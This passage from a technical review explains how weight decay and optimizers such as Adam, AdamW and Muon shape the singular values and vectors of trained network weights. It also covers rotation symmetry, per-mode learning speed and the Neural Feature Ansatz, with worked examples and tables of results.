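$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.33 & 0.33 \\ 0.33 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix},$$

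whose singular vectors lie about 9 degrees from the axes. Without decay, training would end with them on the axes.

### Low rank from small batches

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, found a second route from decay to low rank, which does not need two adjacent factors. In a fully connected layer, the gradient on one example is a rank-one matrix, so the gradient on a batch of $B$ examples has rank at most $B$. Decay steadily shrinks the contribution of old weights. After enough steps, the layer is close to a sum of recent gradients, and the rank of that sum is limited by how many examples the recent batches contained. If the layer's norm settles down, the layer eventually comes within a relative error $\epsilon$ of a matrix with rank at most

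$$\frac{B \ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the width of the layer, but it is loose. In a network 10,000 units wide, trained with batches of 6, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.008$, it limits the rank to about 7,100 for an error of 30%. With batches of 128, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and an error of 10%, the limit is 3.8 million, which is too high to constrain the rank.

The experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and measured rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, larger step sizes and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size had very little effect on the average rank. Results were similar for fully connected networks, another convolutional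 network and a small vision transformer.

The argument makes no assumption about the data, so a trained matrix's low rank is not by itself evidence that the data contain few features. In these experiments, low rank was also only marginally related to accuracy on new images.

### What carries over to AdamW

In plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty and a direct shrinking of the weights are the same thing. In Adam they are not. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient along with everything else, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, applies the decay separately, or "decoupled" from the gradient. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write its two updates as

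$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta' - \eta\lambda\theta,$$

where $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Many pretraining runs use $\lambda = 0.1$.

The decay of imbalance only partly carries over to AdamW. Weight decay still shrinks both Gram matrices at the same rate, but the gradient terms no longer cancel because Adam divides each entry by a different number. Kobayashi and colleagues extended their analysis to momentum, noise and decoupled decay, where the imbalance shrinks exponentially to a level set partly by the noise, but they did not include Adam's division. The rank bound of Galanti and colleagues does not carry over, because dividing each entry of a rank-one matrix by a different number can give it full rank.

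Kobayashi and colleagues' argument about the nuclear norm concerns the point where training converges. If AdamW converges completely and $\lambda$ times each weight is small, it ends where training with an L2 penalty of strength about $\varepsilon\lambda$ would end. Their language models used $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the equivalent penalty is about $10^{-9}$, much too weak to remove a useful mode. Language-model training also doesn't converge in this sense, because batch noise keeps $\sqrt{\hat v}$ well above $\varepsilon$. A rough calculation for that case suggests that decay and gradient balance when the average gradient is about $\lambda\sqrt{\hat v}$ times the weight, so each weight has its own penalty. The value of $\lambda$ alone therefore doesn't determine the threshold for losing a mode, and the case for a low-rank effect under AdamW has to rest on experiments.

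### Attention heads trained with decay

Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW to recall which of 20 tokens had appeared next to a given one. The imbalance between the output and value matrices fell towards zero, faster with stronger weight decay, as the theory for gradient flow predicts. The rank of the head's matrix products also fell.

They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, varying weight decay separately for attention and feed-forward weights. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of the total. Stronger decay on attention weights lowered the rank of both the query-key and the output-value products, and the common setting of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet behaved the same way.

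Attention decay had little effect on prediction. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With feed-forward decay at 0.25, perplexity was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 with attention decay of 0.1, and 11.58 with 0.25. Attention decay of 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity at every strength of feed-forward decay, but the improvement over no attention decay was never more than 1%. So a large change in the spectrum can accompany a small change in perplexity.

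Kobayashi and colleagues examined the first head of each layer in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that corresponding rows of the query and key matrices had nearly the same length, as balance requires. Across all heads, half the sum of the squared weights in each pair of matrices also nearly matched the nuclear norm of their product. This is good evidence that the heads are close to balanced, but weaker evidence that weight decay balanced them. Two matrices with long rows of random entries at the same scale also have rows of nearly equal length, so the heads may have been close to balanced from the start.

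Developers may have reasons to use stronger weight decay than the default of 0.1. Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using several strengths of decay. In models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a decay of 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.3, although 0.1 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. Differences between the spectra of two models may therefore partly reflect how much weight decay their developers chose.

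### Alignment, grokking and random labels

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked singular values and vectors in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. Effective rank generally fell during training in all four, and fell further with stronger weight decay. Very strong decay collapsed the weights altogether.

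Yunis also tested whether adjacent layers share singular vectors, as balanced layers do. The test measured the cosine similarity between vectors of the same rank in the two layers and averaged it over the top ten. Alignment was weak in ordinary training. The top vectors aligned slightly early on, and then the alignment became more diffuse. In the transformer, it was most visible between query and key matrices, which have no nonlinear function between them. Stronger weight decay produced tight alignment only in the transformer, and only at the highest setting, 10, a hundred times the usual value. At that setting, tight alignment appeared even between feed-forward matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

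*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports a similar threshold in fully connected networks that predict a number. On the SGEMM dataset, the weights aligned with the layers' activations when weight decay was 0.001, but not when it was 0.0001, 0.00001 or zero. So we can't assume that a nonlinear network's layers are aligned just because it was trained with some weight decay.

Yunis also tested which singular values the models depend on by deleting half of them in every matrix except the last. Models that kept the larger half performed close to the full model, and stronger weight decay narrowed the remaining gap. Because the test removes hundreds of singular values and their vectors at once, it can't show what any single vector does.

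Weight decay also matters in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early but performs badly on new ones until a sudden improvement much later. Yunis reproduced grokking in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers and takes the remainder, and in a 12-layer network trained on 2,000 MNIST digits. In both, the improvement coincided with a drop in effective rank across the weight matrices. Without decay, a transformer trained on 30% of the possible sums showed neither the drop nor the improvement within the training run. With 90% of the sums, it generalised and had low-rank weights from early in training, even without decay.

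Earlier work found that the transformer solves this task by representing numbers as sines and cosines of a few frequencies, which explains the low rank. This representation probably also limits what individual singular vectors can reveal. The sine and cosine of one frequency play equivalent roles in the task, so their singular values may be nearly equal. In that case, only the plane spanned by the two singular vectors is well determined.

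In a further experiment, Yunis trained a four-layer network on the same CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels, and it fitted both perfectly. With true labels, the middle layers had much lower effective rank and their alignment lasted throughout training, whereas with random labels the alignment appeared and then vanished. The aligned layers formed without weight decay, so here the difference in the spectrum came from regularities in the data. Another image classifier and a speech recogniser gave similar but weaker results.

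### Reshaping a spectrum at little cost

Ordinary decay multiplies every singular value of a matrix by the same factor. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, replaced it with a step that subtracts the same amount from each one. If the optimizer's update on the loss alone gives a matrix $Z = U \Sigma V^\top$, the new weights are

$$W = Z - \eta\lambda\, U V^\top.$$

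This penalises the nuclear norm of each matrix directly. In a single matrix trained by gradient descent, it would shrink modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.2 to roughly 2.5, 0.5 and 0, as ordinary weight decay does in a product of two matrices.

In a language model with 257 million parameters trained using Adam, this form of decay at a strength of 0.7 reduced the average effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. The two models predict text almost equally well, but the one trained without decay spreads its weights over more than twice as many singular directions. The number of large singular values is therefore a poor estimate of how many features a task requires.

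Stronger pressure towards low rank may still make the ranking of modes more useful. Andriianov and colleagues took a model trained under such pressure and cut each matrix down to its effective rank. The model kept its quality, but deeper cuts damaged it sharply. They did not compare the remaining singular vectors with any known features.

The spectrum is much harder to change once training is over. Andriianov and colleagues used spectral decay to fine-tune a 124-million-parameter model on 32.8 million tokens, after it had been trained with ordinary decay. Its effective rank changed appreciably only with a much larger $\lambda$, and at the same effective rank its loss was substantially higher than that of models trained with spectral decay from the start. Training can reach a good solution with many different spectra, but a short round of fine-tuning cannot change one spectrum into another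 without leaving the model with a higher loss.

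## What changes when the optimizer is Adam or Muon?

Most of the guarantees so far assume gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW and increasingly with Muon. Both optimizers rescale the gradient before each step. This can change the order in which a network learns its modes. When more than one solution fits the data, it can also change which one training reaches.

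Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a number specific to that weight. Muon keeps a running average of each weight matrix's gradient and sets every nonzero singular value of that average to 1. If the average is $\sum_i s_i\, p_i q_i^\top$, Muon moves the weights along $-\sum_i p_i q_i^\top$, so weak directions in the gradient get steps as large as strong ones. Practical versions approximate this with a short iteration instead of computing an SVD.

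### Rotating the hidden units

Because of factor symmetry, a two-layer linear network with layers $R W_1$ and $W_2 R^\top$, where $R$ is a rotation, computes the same function as one with layers $W_1$ and $W_2$. By the chain rule, the first layer's gradient changes from $g_1$ to $R g_1$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$R W_1 - \eta R g_1 = R\,(W_1 - \eta g_1).$$

The second layer behaves in the same way. The two networks therefore remain rotated copies of each other, with the same product, throughout training.

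Adam breaks this relation because it squares the gradient entry by entry, so its scales do not rotate with the weights. Suppose a rotation turns the gradient $(5, 0)$ into $(3, 4)$. Squaring the original entries gives $(25, 0)$, which the same rotation would turn into $(15, 20)$, but squaring the new entries gives $(9, 16)$.

The difference affects the function after a single step. Suppose a network with one input, one output and two hidden units has to learn the product 1. One copy has weights $(0.1, 0)$ in both layers, and a rotated copy has $(0.06, 0.08)$ in both, so both products start at 0.01. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the step size. With a step size of 0.01, both layers become $(0.11, 0)$ in the first copy and $(0.07, 0.09)$ in the rotated one, giving products of 0.0121 and 0.0130.

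In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Devender Singh works out which optimizers treat rotated copies alike. Let $G$ be the gradient of the second layer, and consider rules that compute the update $\Phi(G)$ from the current gradient alone. Adapting a known theorem, Singh shows that a rule treats all rotated copies alike exactly when

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G,$$

where $H$ is a matrix that depends only on $GG^\top$. Any such rule works because rotating the hidden space leaves $GG^\top$ unchanged.

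The proof of the converse starts with an orthogonal matrix that fixes the row space of $G$ and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. This matrix leaves $G$ unchanged, so it must leave the update unchanged too. The update's rows therefore lie in the row space of $G$, so the update equals $HG$ for some matrix $H$. Two gradients with the same $GG^\top$ differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the same $H$ works for both.

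Gradient descent has this form, with $H$ a multiple of the identity. So does Muon without its running average. With the average, Muon's updates still rotate with the weights, because averages of gradients do. No rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry has this form. Adam is unaffected by swapping hidden units or flipping their signs, but other rotations do affect it.

Adam no longer depends on the choice of axes if it divides every weight's average gradient by the same number, the root of the average squared gradient over both layers. Rotation leaves that number unchanged. Using one scale for all weights changes only how fast the network moves along its path. Results about where gradient flow goes then carry over, but results about how long it takes do not.

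### Nine optimizers on one recovery task

Singh tested nine optimizers on matrix sensing, where the task was to recover a 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements, twice the matrix's degrees of freedom. The model was a product of two 40×40 matrices, with entries initialized at a scale of 0.001 and trained without weight decay. All nine optimizers fitted the measurements almost perfectly. The table shows the recovery error, the size of the difference between the learned and true matrices divided by the size of the true one.

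| Optimizer | Treats rotated copies alike | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.00 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Adam with one shared scale | yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | no | 0.42 | 10.6 |
| Signum | no | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | no | 0.57 | 14.4 |

Shampoo rescales the gradient using Gram matrices accumulated over training. Lion and signum move each weight by the sign of an averaged gradient. RMSProp and Adafactor are related to Adam.

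These are averages over three random seeds, at the step size that gave each optimizer its best recovery. Every run in the upper group had a lower error than every run in the lower group, although the closest two runs had errors of 0.31 and 0.34. Tuning does not explain Adam's result, because its error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five step sizes spanning a hundredfold range. Muon was much more sensitive to step size. At its smallest step size, it also fitted the measurements, but its recovery error was 0.91.

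To isolate the cause, Singh built a family of optimizers between Adam and the version with one shared scale. If $\sqrt{v}$ is a weight's own scale and $\bar s$ is the shared one, the new optimizer divides by

$$(\sqrt{v})^{\,p}\;\bar s^{\,1-p},$$

apart from a small constant. Setting $p = 1$ gives Adam, and $p = 0$ gives the shared scale. As $p$ fell from 1 to 0, the recovery error fell steadily from 0.57 through 0.46, 0.35 and 0.26 to 0.20. The effective rank fell too, from 14.5 to 5.4. The error also fell steadily at four of five fixed step sizes, but not at the largest.

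Lowering $p$ both makes the scales more equal and restores the symmetry. A further variant gave each row of a factor its own scale, averaged over the hidden units, which restores the symmetry but still lets different rows move at different speeds. Its recovery error of 0.46 closed about 30% of the gap between Adam and the shared scale, and its effective rank of 9.0 closed about 60% of the corresponding gap. Singh attributes the 30% to the broken symmetry and the rest to unequal scales. This split is rough, since the variant's error had a standard deviation of 0.11 over three seeds. Averaging also makes the scales within each row equal, so the test cannot fully separate the two causes.

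Rotating the starting weights changed the matrix Adam fitted by 33% on average, while swapping hidden units and flipping their signs changed it only by rounding error. The average recovery error was almost the same before rotation (0.544) and after (0.537). This is expected, because rotating Gaussian random weights gives another equally likely set of weights, so no choice of hidden coordinates is better on average.

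### Where the sorting fails

Singh repeated the test on matrices up to 256×256, with ten seeds and 40,000 steps. Gradient descent, shared-scale Adam and Muon still had lower average errors than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor at every size. At the largest size, the average error was 0.41 for gradient descent, 0.55 for shared-scale Adam, 0.00 for Muon, and between 0.71 and 0.90 for the other four.

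Signum and Shampoo were exceptions. With the longer training and a gradually shrinking step size, signum recovered the matrix almost exactly at every size from 64 up, although it treats rotated copies differently. Its success depended on large steps and on a target of exactly low rank. Shampoo treats rotated copies alike, but with a fixed damping constant it did worse than Adam at four of the five larger sizes. Singh also constructed an optimizer that treats rotated copies alike but has a recovery error of 0.61 on the 40×40 task, worse than Adam's. Treating rotated copies alike is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good recovery.

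The link between Adam and high rank also does not always hold on real data. Singh trained factored matrices to fill in missing values in four hyperspectral images, which record each pixel's brightness at many wavelengths. At a very small step size, shared-scale Adam's matrix differed from gradient descent's by less than 0.1%. Adam's differed by 5% to 18%, and smaller steps did not close the gap. Adam's matrix had a higher effective rank than gradient descent's on three images and a lower one on the fourth. When Adam and gradient descent each used their best step size, neither consistently predicted the missing values better.

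The number of layers may matter too. In *Combining Explicit and Implicit Regularization for Efficient Learning in Deep Networks*, Zhao (2023) trained linear networks to complete 100×100 matrices of rank 5. With three or more layers, Adam reached almost exactly the right rank in about a tenth of the steps gradient descent needed. Singh's recovery experiments used products of two matrices, so they do not show that Adam loses the low-rank bias in products of more matrices.

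### Twin transformers

Attention heads have the same freedom, since rotating a head's query and key matrices together leaves every attention score unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers, each with two layers of four heads, to add numbers modulo 47. Both transformers in a pair started with the same function and saw the same data in the same order, but one started with its query and key matrices rotated. As a control, other pairs differed only by random changes of about $10^{-7}$ in the weights.

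After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated twins differed by about 0.4%, more than 10,000 times the difference between the control pair's outputs. By the end of training, the twins' query-key products differed by 56% of their size. Rotated twins trained with stochastic gradient descent or shared-scale Adam differed only by about as much as rounding error would produce. Muon's rotated twins diverged later in training, but its control pair diverged by a similar amount, which suggests that the cause was numerical instability rather than the rotation.

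Decomposing the products instead of the separate factors therefore does not entirely remove the effect of the arbitrary hidden coordinates. Rotating these coordinates at any one moment leaves the product unchanged, but Adam's later updates to it depend on the coordinates in which training started. The 56% is a distance between whole matrices, so it does not show how far individual singular vectors turned.

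The networks in the addition task generalised poorly, with about 40% accuracy on held-out sums. A six-layer model trained on text provides stronger evidence. Its twins ended with nearly equal validation losses, 1.579 and 1.585, and in a related run on text the query-key products differed by 54%.

Singh also measured the effective rank of the change training made to each query-key product in the addition task. The change is more informative than the final product here, because the heads started with full-rank products at an ordinary scale. The average was 12.3 for stochastic gradient descent, 14.2 for shared-scale Adam and 17.1 for Adam. Muon reached 17.8 after the same number of steps, but its loss was still higher than gradient descent's. When Singh compared all four at the same training loss, Muon's figure was 14.3 and Adam's was 17.3, so a comparison of spectra can depend on when in training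 it is made.

These experiments leave out weight decay and do not test which optimizer gives the best model. They show that hidden coordinates affect Adam's solution, but Singh gives no theorem for predicting the solution's rank from the update rule.

### How fast each mode grows

Optimizers that respect the rotation symmetry can still differ in how quickly they strengthen weak modes relative to strong ones. Sabanayagam and Lucey derived this relative speed for several optimizers, assuming that the layers are balanced, that their modes already line up with those of the target matrix, and that every entry of the target is observed.

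In the earlier two-mode example, two balanced layers each carried a mode with strength $a$, and gradient flow gave $da/dt = a(\mu - a^2)$, where $\mu$ is the target strength in the product. Ideal Muon, which uses the exact SVD and no running average, keeps only the sign of the right-hand side:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \operatorname{sign}(\mu - a^2).$$

Under Muon, $a$ grows at a constant speed until the mode is complete. It reaches half its final strength when $a^2 = \mu/2$, so from a start of $a_0$,

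$$t_{\text{half}} = \sqrt{\mu/2} - a_0.$$

In that example, the targets were 3 and 1, and both modes started at $a_0 = 0.01$. Gradient descent half-learned the strong mode at $t \approx 1.72$ and the weak one at $t \approx 4.61$. Muon half-learned the weak mode first, at $t \approx 0.70$, and the strong one at $t \approx 1.21$.

| Time | Gradient descent, target 3 | Gradient descent, target 1 | Muon, target 3 | Muon, target 1 |
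|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.002 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.53 | 0.005 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The table shows that the optimizers learn the modes in different orders. Muon gives both modes the same strength until the weak one reaches its target at $t = 0.99$. The weak mode is half-learned first only because its target is smaller. The units of time depend on the step size, so the table does not show which optimizer is faster in practice.

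Extra layers slow the growth of weak modes much less under Muon than under gradient descent. Under Muon, a mode's strength in the product takes 0.09 units of time to grow from 0.0001 to 0.01 with two layers and 0.17 with three, regardless of its target strength $\mu$. Under gradient descent, the same growth takes about $2.3/\mu$ with two layers and $16.9/\mu$ with three.

Muon can quickly remove modes that the data do not support, as well as quickly learn weak ones. If a mode's target strength is zero, Muon takes 0.22 units of time to shrink it from 0.1 to 0.01 in a two-layer network, compared with 45 for gradient descent. The mode reaches exactly zero soon afterwards under Muon, whereas gradient descent only approaches zero.

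Adam follows nearly the same law as Muon in this idealised setting. If its running averages equal the current gradient and its square, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{a(\mu - a^2)}{a\,|\mu - a^2| + \varepsilon}.$$

With the usual $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the gradient at the start of the example is about a million times larger than $\varepsilon$, so the right-hand side is close to 1. Adam behaves like gradient descent only when the gradient falls well below $\varepsilon$. Sabanayagam and Lucey's derivation for Adam also requires the modes to lie along the coordinates of the weight matrices. Rotating the hidden units would destroy that alignment, which is why this law can differ from Singh's results for ordinary random starts.

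Early in training, Shampoo's scale is nearly constant and modes grow as they do under gradient descent. Later, the accumulated gradients let weaker modes catch up, but they also make it harder to remove modes that have already grown.

If every entry of the target is observed, all these differences are temporary, because gradient descent and ideal Muon reach the same matrix. The derivation uses the full gradient at every step. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that noise from small batches restores Muon's bias towards learning simple structure first, so the simultaneous growth in the table may not describe ordinary training well.

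### When the data leave a choice

When several matrices fit the data, the pace affects which one training reaches. In the earlier problem with a single measurement, an exact fit required $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$, and a two-layer network trained by gradient descent ended at $w_1 = 0.995$ and $w_2 = 0.010$. Ideal Muon strengthens both modes equally from an equal start and stops when they satisfy the equation, at $w_1 = w_2 = 2/3$. This solution is a multiple of the identity matrix, with an effective rank of 2, compared with 1.06 for the gradient descent solution. Because its singular values are equal, its singular vectors are not determined.

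Yet Muon recovered Singh's rank-3 matrix almost perfectly, probably because 462 measurements constrain the solution far more than one does. A mode that is absent from the true matrix may grow at first, but it later worsens the fit, and Muon can then remove it quickly. So equal growth alone does not determine whether the final matrix will have low rank.

Singh tested what happens when the true matrix is only approximately low-rank, by adding a weak tail spread over its other 37 modes. The tail's share of the matrix's total squared size determined which optimizer did best:

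| Share in the tail | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 12% | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Muon recovered the matrix better than gradient descent when the tail was very weak, but lost its advantage when the tail reached about 4%. With limited measurements, an optimizer that readily strengthens weak modes can fit the wrong ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) raises a related concern that, depending on the data, Muon can be more likely to learn spurious features because it doesn't progress gradually from strong modes to weak ones.

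### Results about gradients and margins

The correction for finite steps of gradient descent, which explained the effect of label noise on the identity task, penalises the squared length of the gradient. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2024) derives the corresponding term for Adam when each step uses the whole dataset. This term contains the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and with the usual settings it works against reducing that sum. Unlike the gradient's length, this sum changes when the coordinates are rotated. The result concerns how steep the loss is near a solution and does not predict singular vectors, so the label-noise argument would need a new derivation for Adam.

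Several recent theorems describe Adam's margins in classification, where the margin is the network's smallest output in favour of the correct class, relative to the size of its weights. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study $L$-layer networks without bias terms that separate two classes perfectly and are trained on the whole dataset at each step, with the loss going to zero. If the step size at step $t$ shrinks faster than $t^{1/L - 1}$, Adam favours a large margin relative to the network's largest weight. With a constant step size and more than two layers, they prove that no nontrivial convex measure of weight size describes the margin Adam favours for every deep linear network and dataset. The limiting direction of the weights can then depend on where training started.

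These theorems cover the direction of the whole weight vector after very long training. They do not show that each layer approaches rank one, which Ji and Telgarsky proved for gradient descent in linear networks. They also do not show that a layer's singular vectors match features.

### Directions, rankings and causal use

If the data determine the whole matrix, any optimizer that converges will reach the same singular vectors. If more than one matrix fits the data, Adam's singular vectors may depend on the starting coordinates of the hidden units. Training from several rotated initializations would test this directly, because a vector that appears in every run cannot be an artifact of those coordinates.

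An optimizer without the low-rank bias can still find the right leading singular vectors. Suppose the true matrix has a single mode of strength 1, and an optimizer finds this mode and 32 weaker ones of strength 0.1, all in perpendicular directions. The leading singular vectors are exactly right, but the recovery error is $0.1\sqrt{32} \approx 0.57$, the same as Adam's in Singh's experiment, and the effective rank is about 24. These two measures are therefore not enough to distinguish this case from one in which the leading vectors are wrong. Franco and colleagues report attention heads in language models whose singular vectors align with features, and developers usually train such models with Adam or AdamW.

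The singular vectors of a single layer call for more caution than those of the product, because neither Adam nor Muon generally keeps adjacent layers balanced. In Singh's recovery task, the difference between the two layers' hidden-side Gram matrices ended with a size of 0.06 under gradient descent, 1.65 under Muon and 5.4 under Adam. Each Gram matrix would have a size of roughly 22 if the layers were balanced and had recovered the true matrix. Muon still recovered the product almost perfectly, so an analyst could find the right modes in the product but distorted ones in a layer.

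Singular values rank the modes less reliably before training ends. In the two-mode example, gradient descent temporarily exaggerates the strong mode's lead, whereas Muon gives both modes the same strength for the first 0.99 units of time. Because the strengths are equal during that period, the singular vectors are not uniquely determined. If the modes started with slightly different strengths, the singular vectors would be very sensitive to noise.

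Muon removes one distortion caused by unequal starting strengths. In the earlier example, where both modes fit the measurement equally well, gradient descent on two layers turned starting strengths of 0.0002 and 0.0001 into 0.67 and 0.33. Ideal Muon would end at 0.503 and 0.497, which reflects the modes' equal usefulness much better, but the individual vectors are again unstable because the strengths are nearly equal.

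These results about optimizers do not show which modes a trained network uses. A causal test can delete a mode and check whether the loss rises, but the result is hard to interpret when more than one matrix fits the data. Suppose that the matrix with 32 extra modes fits every measurement, as does the true matrix that produced the data. The contributions of the extra modes must then cancel in each measurement. Deleting one of them would usually upset the cancellation and raise the loss, because the network uses that mode to fit its training data even though the true matrix has no such mode.

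## Do the results hold for nonlinear networks?

A linear network applies the same matrix to every input, so one SVD describes everything it computes. In a ReLU network, each input switches some units on and others off, and the matrix the network applies depends on which units are on. No single SVD describes the whole map, and gradient flow no longer keeps adjacent layers balanced. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to relate a trained layer's singular vectors to what the network does with its inputs.

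### Sensitivity and the Neural Feature Ansatz

One way to find the input directions that matter to a network is to measure how fast its output changes along them. For a network with one output $f(x)$, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) over $n$ examples is

$$A = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

For any unit vector $z$, $z^\top A z$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $z$. The top eigenvector of $A$ is therefore the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. For a network with several outputs, $A$ is the sum of the outputs' AGOPs. For a deeper layer, $A$ uses gradients with respect to that layer's input.

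Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the Gram matrix of every trained layer is proportional to its AGOP. Later versions of this Neural Feature Ansatz allow a power $\alpha > 0$:

$$W^\top W \propto A^\alpha.$$

Raising a symmetric matrix to a power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors. If the ansatz holds, a layer's right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of the AGOP, and those with larger singular values have more effect on the output. An analyst could then learn from the weights alone which directions the network uses.

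For linear networks with balanced layers, the ansatz follows from the earlier relation $P^\top P = (W_1^\top W_1)^L$, where $P$ is the product of all $L$ layers. The gradient is the same at every input, so $A = P^\top P$ and

$$W_1^\top W_1 = A^{1/L}.$$

Tansley and colleagues also proved that, under gradient flow with weight decay, networks that start unbalanced approach this relation over time. The exponent depends on the network's depth, so no single value works for every network.

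In one of their experiments, on a network with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between $W_1^\top W_1$ and $A^{1/5}$ rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. The two matrices were already very similar when the weights were random. Taking a fifth root makes the eigenvalues of any matrix more nearly equal, so $A^{1/5}$ is closer to a multiple of the identity than the AGOP $A$ is. A similarity of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that training has aligned the two matrices.

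### Evidence from trained classifiers

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between a layer's Gram matrix and its AGOP was above 0.85. They subtracted the starting weights before computing the Gram matrices, so this figure applies to the change in the weights during training. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

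Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the ansatz to find out what one of these networks relied on. The network judged whether a person was wearing lipstick, with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of its first layer's Gram matrix, which gives the total squared weight on each pixel, was largest around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.66%, compared with 27.22% when they replaced the eyes instead. So the network used the region with large weights, although the experiment tested groups of pixels rather than individual singular vectors.

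The AGOP is also useful outside neural networks. A kernel machine predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples, and it normally cannot learn features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues enabled it to do so by repeatedly fitting the machine, computing its AGOP and stretching the inputs along the directions with large eigenvalues. In a later comparison on 120 tabular datasets, this raised average accuracy from 83.71% to 85.10%.

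### Two features and no preferred singular vectors

Tansley and colleagues found a simple function for which the ansatz fails at every power:

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0).$$

A network with two ReLU units computes it exactly if the first layer is the identity matrix and both output weights are 1. Each unit represents one coordinate, so there is no doubt about what the two features are. The Gram matrix of the first layer is

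$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient has a 1 for each positive coordinate and a 0 for each negative one. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, each coordinate is positive half the time and both are positive a quarter of the time, so

$$A = \frac14 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $A$ are the diagonals $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues 3/4 and 1/4. These eigenvalues remain unequal when raised to any positive power, so no positive power of $A$ is proportional to the identity.

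Neither matrix identifies the two features. The singular values of the weights are equal, so any pair of perpendicular directions is a valid set of singular vectors. The eigenvectors of the AGOP are well determined, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with both features. The output is most sensitive along the sum of the coordinates because both units are often active together.

Common measures of agreement do not detect this failure. The Pearson correlation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, compares how the entries of two matrices vary around their averages. Here it is 1, because $A_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{4}(W^\top W)_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{4}$ for every entry. A matrix with four entries is an extreme case, but it shows that a high correlation does not guarantee matching eigenvectors.

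Tansley and colleagues also made the ansatz hold without changing the function, by adding a third hidden unit with input weights $(1,1)$ and output weight 0. The Gram matrix becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, which is proportional to the AGOP. The layer's top singular vector is now $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, but only because of the added unit.

A small change to the function reverses the situation. Suppose the network computes $2\max(x_1,0) + \max(x_2,0)$, and each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same size, as weight decay favours. Then

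$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

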